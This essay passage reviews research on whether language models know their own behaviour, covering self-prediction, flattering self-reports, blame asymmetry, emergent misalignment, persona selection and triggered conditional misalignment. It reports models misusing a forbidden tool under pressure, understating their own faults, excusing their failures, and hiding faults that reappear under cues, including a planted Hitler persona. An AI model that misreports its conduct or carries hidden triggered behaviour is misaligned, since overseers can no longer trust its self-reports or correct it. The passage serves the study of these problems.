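To show that it knows something about itself, a model has to predict its own behavior better than it would by describing AI agents in general. Suppose that all models give in more often about moral philosophy than about arithmetic. A model that has read a lot about AI assistants may know this and correctly predict the same of itself, but its prediction would be equally right about any other model. The general question checks for this, and without it, +0.24 would look like modest self-knowledge. Nisbett and Bellows used strangers' guesses as the same kind of check on the students who judged the job applicant.

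Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether each model's answers about itself matched its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. When models were given the exact questions, their answers correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour. The average of what the other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (+0.35) than its own answers did. That comparison slightly favours the average, because averaging several answers removes some of their errors. The small difference between +0.27 and +0.25 is harder to dismiss as an effect of the method.

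These results would be unsurprising if the models all behaved alike, since no model would have anything particular to know about itself. On plain exam scores they nearly did, with only about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variation specific to a model. In the airline test the figure was about 97 per cent. Models predicted their own behaviour in that test a little better when asked about themselves (+0.11) than when asked about AI agents in general (−0.09), but the other models' answers predicted it better still (+0.24), and each score rests on only seven situations per model. The airline test also unfolds over a long conversation, and the predictor saw only the beginning.

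Past conduct was not a very good guide either. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios resembling the original tests, but how the tested models behaved in these predicted their behaviour in the original tests at only +0.14. Hartshorne and May had similar trouble predicting from one test of honesty whether a child would cheat on another. So models may describe themselves badly partly because their behaviour depends on details that no general description includes. Yet the average behaviour of other models in the same situations predicted a model's behaviour at +0.53, so a good deal was predictable from the situation.

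### Flattering answers

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the models' predictions more favorable. In the six tests where a high rate is bad, models that had only a description put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. When they saw the exact questions, the difference was about 9 points. Asking about "you" also raised their predictions of their exam scores, so they were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves.

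Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it describes the data rather than confirming a prediction. A lower estimate for oneself is flattery only if it is false, and the models' self-reports were too low compared with what they did, by 19 points on average and by 42 points in a test of whether they would misuse a forbidden tool under pressure. People also rate their own morality too favourably, and Epley and Dunning's students predicted other people's charity more accurately than their own.

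A model might know how it would behave and deny it. In the test with the forbidden tool, models denied that any named model would do such a thing, but gave more varied answers about AI agents in general. To make admission easier, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys about embarrassing behaviour. The model reads a list of actions and reports only how many it would take. Comparing this count with its count for a list without the sensitive action gives an estimate for that action. In four tests on the six smaller models, these estimates still did not predict behaviour (0.00). This suggests that the models were not simply hiding what they knew, although Blandfort and Pawar say they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

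Larger models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate. In the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for leading models than for smaller ones, with a margin of error of about ±0.15. Where leading models did predict their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models' behaviour better.

One could instead teach a model about itself. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, and the models learned to predict the kind of behaviour they had studied. But the training also changed how they behaved, so a model might accurately describe how it behaved before the training but not how it behaves now. Bauer would have a similar problem if she tested herself on her other friends' records.

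### Describing one's style

The friend's question about character is closer to asking whether one gives in more than others do than to predicting where one will give in. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares models with one another in this way. Personality questionnaires for people cover matters such as how outgoing someone is, which may not suit a language model, so Contreras wrote 300 new statements about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model rated every statement 30 times. Their answers were very consistent and formed five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

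Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. A model's description of itself hardly matched how people rated it (average correlation 0.09, 95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.18). The ratings were noisy, since each person saw only a few replies, but by Contreras's estimate they were reliable enough to have shown correlations of 0.55 or more.

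Guardedness is the most striking case. People's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five traits, yet they correlated with the models' own descriptions at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, though with only 25 models even this could be chance. Under Vazire's theory, we would expect closer agreement on a trait that is easy to observe and not very embarrassing. But models that called themselves verbose did not reliably write longer replies.

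These traits concern style more than morality, so the study does not show whether a model knows that it is dishonest or cruel. But a model can give the same wrong description thirty times, so consistency is poor evidence of accuracy. Other models may be poor judges too. On responsiveness, models' self-descriptions agreed much better with ratings by three other language models (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18). This was one of several comparisons and might not hold up, but it is a reason for caution when using one model to check another's account of itself.

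People also act differently from what they say they value. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and benevolence, then asked them to choose between courses of action in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each option expressed a different value. Stated values correlated with choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values to compare, the difference means little. The ten models chose almost identically, so a model could also have described its choices well just by knowing what models usually choose.

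### Blame as actor and as observer

A person who arrives late tends to blame the traffic, while the colleague who waited for her thinks she is disorganised. Psychologists call this the actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models for it in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of an AI agent failing a task, each leaving it unclear whether the agent or its circumstances were at fault. For example, a program might have timed out because the server was slow or because the agent had written it badly. Each model judged every case twice, once as the agent and once as an outside reviewer.

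In 5 to 31 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of case, a model blamed circumstances when it played the agent but blamed the agent when it played the reviewer. It did the opposite in 1 to 10 per cent. If the changes were random, the two patterns should have been about equally common, so most models did favour whichever party they were playing.

One exception to this leniency was failures involving a human user, where GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both points of view in 94 of 100 cases. The cases had no correct answer, so we cannot say that this was too harsh. But it suggests that a model may excuse itself more readily to another AI agent than to a person, perhaps because its training rewards accepting blame from users.

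Li and colleagues told the models which role to take, so no model was judging its own conduct. The results show that taking the agent's role changes a model's judgement, but they don't show how a model would judge a mistake it had really made.

In further tests, Li and colleagues used failures whose cause they knew. They trained a small model to state its first reaction, argue against it and then decide. On financial questions, it named the right cause in 71 per cent of cases. Three larger models without this training did so in 43 to 55 per cent when asked to both give a first reaction and argue against it. Butler's advice to judge one's own act as if someone else had done it has a similar purpose, though Li's model was also given evidence about each failure.

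### Models that call themselves harmful

So far, the models seem to be poor judges of themselves and tend to err in their own favour. But some models justifiably describe themselves as bad. Jan Betley and colleagues found that extra training in writing code with hidden security flaws also made a model malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) examined whether such models are aware of this change.

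Researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 either on insecure code or on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then retrained them on secure code or correct answers. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models whether they were, for example, good or evil, honest or dishonest, harmless or harmful, without showing them examples of their behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst, the models' ratings of themselves rose from 0.04 before the harmful training to 0.53 after it, then fell to 0.19 after retraining.

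The trivia models may have called themselves harmful because they had learned to give false answers. "Harmful" would have been a false answer before that training, and the models may have given it out of the same habit, even though it was now true. This cannot fully explain the results, because the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues concede that the self-description may itself be learned behaviour rather than the result of introspection. Their measures also did not include a question about AI assistants in general, so a model that had become hostile might have said the same about any assistant.

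Even so, the description was roughly right and changed in the right direction both times. Someone who could ask the model only one question would have learned something from the answer. It would be as if Bauer's friend asked a physician who had become cruel to everyone on the ward whether she was a kind person, and she said no.

### Large changes and small differences

Perhaps models can detect a large change in themselves but not the finer differences that Blandfort and Pawar or Contreras asked about. The results from Vaugrante and colleagues give some support to this. These are their averages for the three model sizes, again from 0 to 1:

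| Training | Measured harmfulness | Harmfulness by the model's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The two columns measure different things, so the closeness of 0.24 and 0.23 means little. But they should rank the models in the same order, and they don't. The retrained trivia models were slightly more harmful than the insecure-code models, yet rated themselves much less harmful. They even rated themselves as less harmful than the retrained code models did, though the retrained code models behaved better.

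Most of this mismatch comes from the smaller models. The largest trivia model became nearly harmless again after retraining. The published averages imply that the two smaller ones improved only from about 0.67 to a little over 0.55, although their self-ratings fell as well. Those self-ratings seem to reflect that the models had been trained to be better, but not how little they had improved.

A rough measure can also look much more accurate when the models being measured differ widely. Suppose a model's rating of itself is its true harmfulness plus an error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The ratings would correlate with the truth at about 0.83 among models whose harmfulness has a standard deviation of 0.3, but at only about 0.24 if that standard deviation were 0.05. Vaugrante and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 across their 15 models, and much of it must reflect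 the large changes they had produced.

This cannot fully explain the results of Blandfort and Pawar. If a model had even a rough sense of its own tendencies, its answers about itself should have been slightly better than its answers about AI agents in general, and their figures allow an advantage of at most about 0.03. The studies also differ in that one compared situations and the other compared stages of training. Neither study ran a direct test, which would train copies of the same model on increasing amounts of harmful material and record when each copy's description of itself began to change.

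### Does one bad act bring in a whole character?

It is odd that training a model to write bad code can make it malicious in general. Marks and colleagues offer an explanation they call the persona selection model, which they don't claim to have invented. While a model learns to predict text, it learns to imitate many characters, because predicting what a person will say next requires some grasp of what that person is like. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant. If developers then train the Assistant to do something bad, the model becomes more like a character who would do it.

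This amounts to inferring a character from an act and then behaving as that character would. The inference can follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to the Assistant being helpful and 1 per cent to its being malicious. A helpful assistant inserts a security flaw into someone's code 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one does so 50 per cent of the time. After one such example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to about 34 per cent, and after two independent examples to about 96 per cent. These figures are invented, and they leave out other possibilities, such as a merely careless assistant. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to say that training is only this kind of inference.

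If a user asks for flawed code to show a class, a helpful assistant is as likely to write it as a malicious one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the example should teach the model nothing about the Assistant's character. Consistent with this, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on identical code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, did not become malicious in ordinary conversation. Marks and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Developers now use this idea in inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt during training that makes bad behaviour seem acceptable.

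Evidence from inside the models also supports the persona explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after harmful training and found several patterns that they linked to misaligned characters. One pattern, which they called the toxic persona, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. According to Marks and colleagues, it also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it makes the model's behaviour worse while weakening it makes the behaviour better. This is better evidence than any self-report from the model, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect change.

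Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, told Qureshi that nobody has a full explanation of it. Networks can learn very narrow habits, so a model could in principle have become malicious only when writing code. He suspects it is easier to turn the Assistant into a generally bad character, of which the training text has many, than into one who is malicious when writing Python and kind otherwise. If so, models generalize about character much as Bauer's friend does when she concludes from one spiteful report that a woman is vindictive. A character with the mixed traits Miller describes would be harder to produce.

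The hypothesis also helps to explain why a model's account of itself can sound sincere and be wrong. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including words about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. They think the model supplied a secret that would suit an AI in a story. If so, it attributed to itself a bad motive that it did not have.

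But the hypothesis may explain too much. The models that called themselves harmful fit one familiar character, the villain who admits to being one, and the models that understated their faults fit another, the hypocrite. Unless we can predict which character a given kind of training will select, neither result is evidence for or against the hypothesis.

Marks and colleagues also do not know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. In one test, a user's message said that a coin would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it tends to avoid. The model had to continue the user's message, not the Assistant's reply, and 88 per cent of the time it wrote that the coin had favoured the preferred task. An earlier version, which had only learned to predict text, showed no such preference in tests of this kind. Perhaps the Assistant's preferences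 affected what the model wrote for the user, or perhaps the preference did not belong to any character. If it belonged to no character, even an Assistant that knew its own character perfectly would miss part of the reason for what the model does.

### When the remedy hides the fault

Changing the stated reason for a bad act may protect a model's character only in the situations people usually test. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had received harmful training along with one of three remedies: mixing in harmless examples, retraining on harmless examples afterwards, or giving an innocent reason for the bad behaviour. All three greatly reduced misbehaviour on standard tests, often to almost nothing, but it returned when a question resembled the harmful training in some way, even if the question was innocent.

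Some of these effects were small. After learning to write insecure code for supposedly educational purposes, GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 7 per cent of its answers were harmful when the question had a similar educational framing. GPT-4o showed no clear effect. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial, and say the remedies may still be worth using. In a follow-up, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts were better at bringing back the bad behaviour when they made the model's internal activity resemble its activity during the original training. Measuring this similarity might help developers find such prompts before users do.

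A model with a hidden fault of this sort has what Doris would call a local trait. It is like a physician who retaliates only when humiliated and has worked for years on a ward where people are polite. People who knew her only there would call her forgiving, and she might sincerely agree.

What a model says about itself can depend on the same cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless biographical details that together pointed to Adolf Hitler, and added an instruction to make the odd answers seem like role-play. When asked their name with that instruction, most of the resulting models called themselves Hitler nearly every time, but they rarely or never did so without it, as in an ordinary conversation. In some of these models, an instruction with the opposite meaning had a similar effect.
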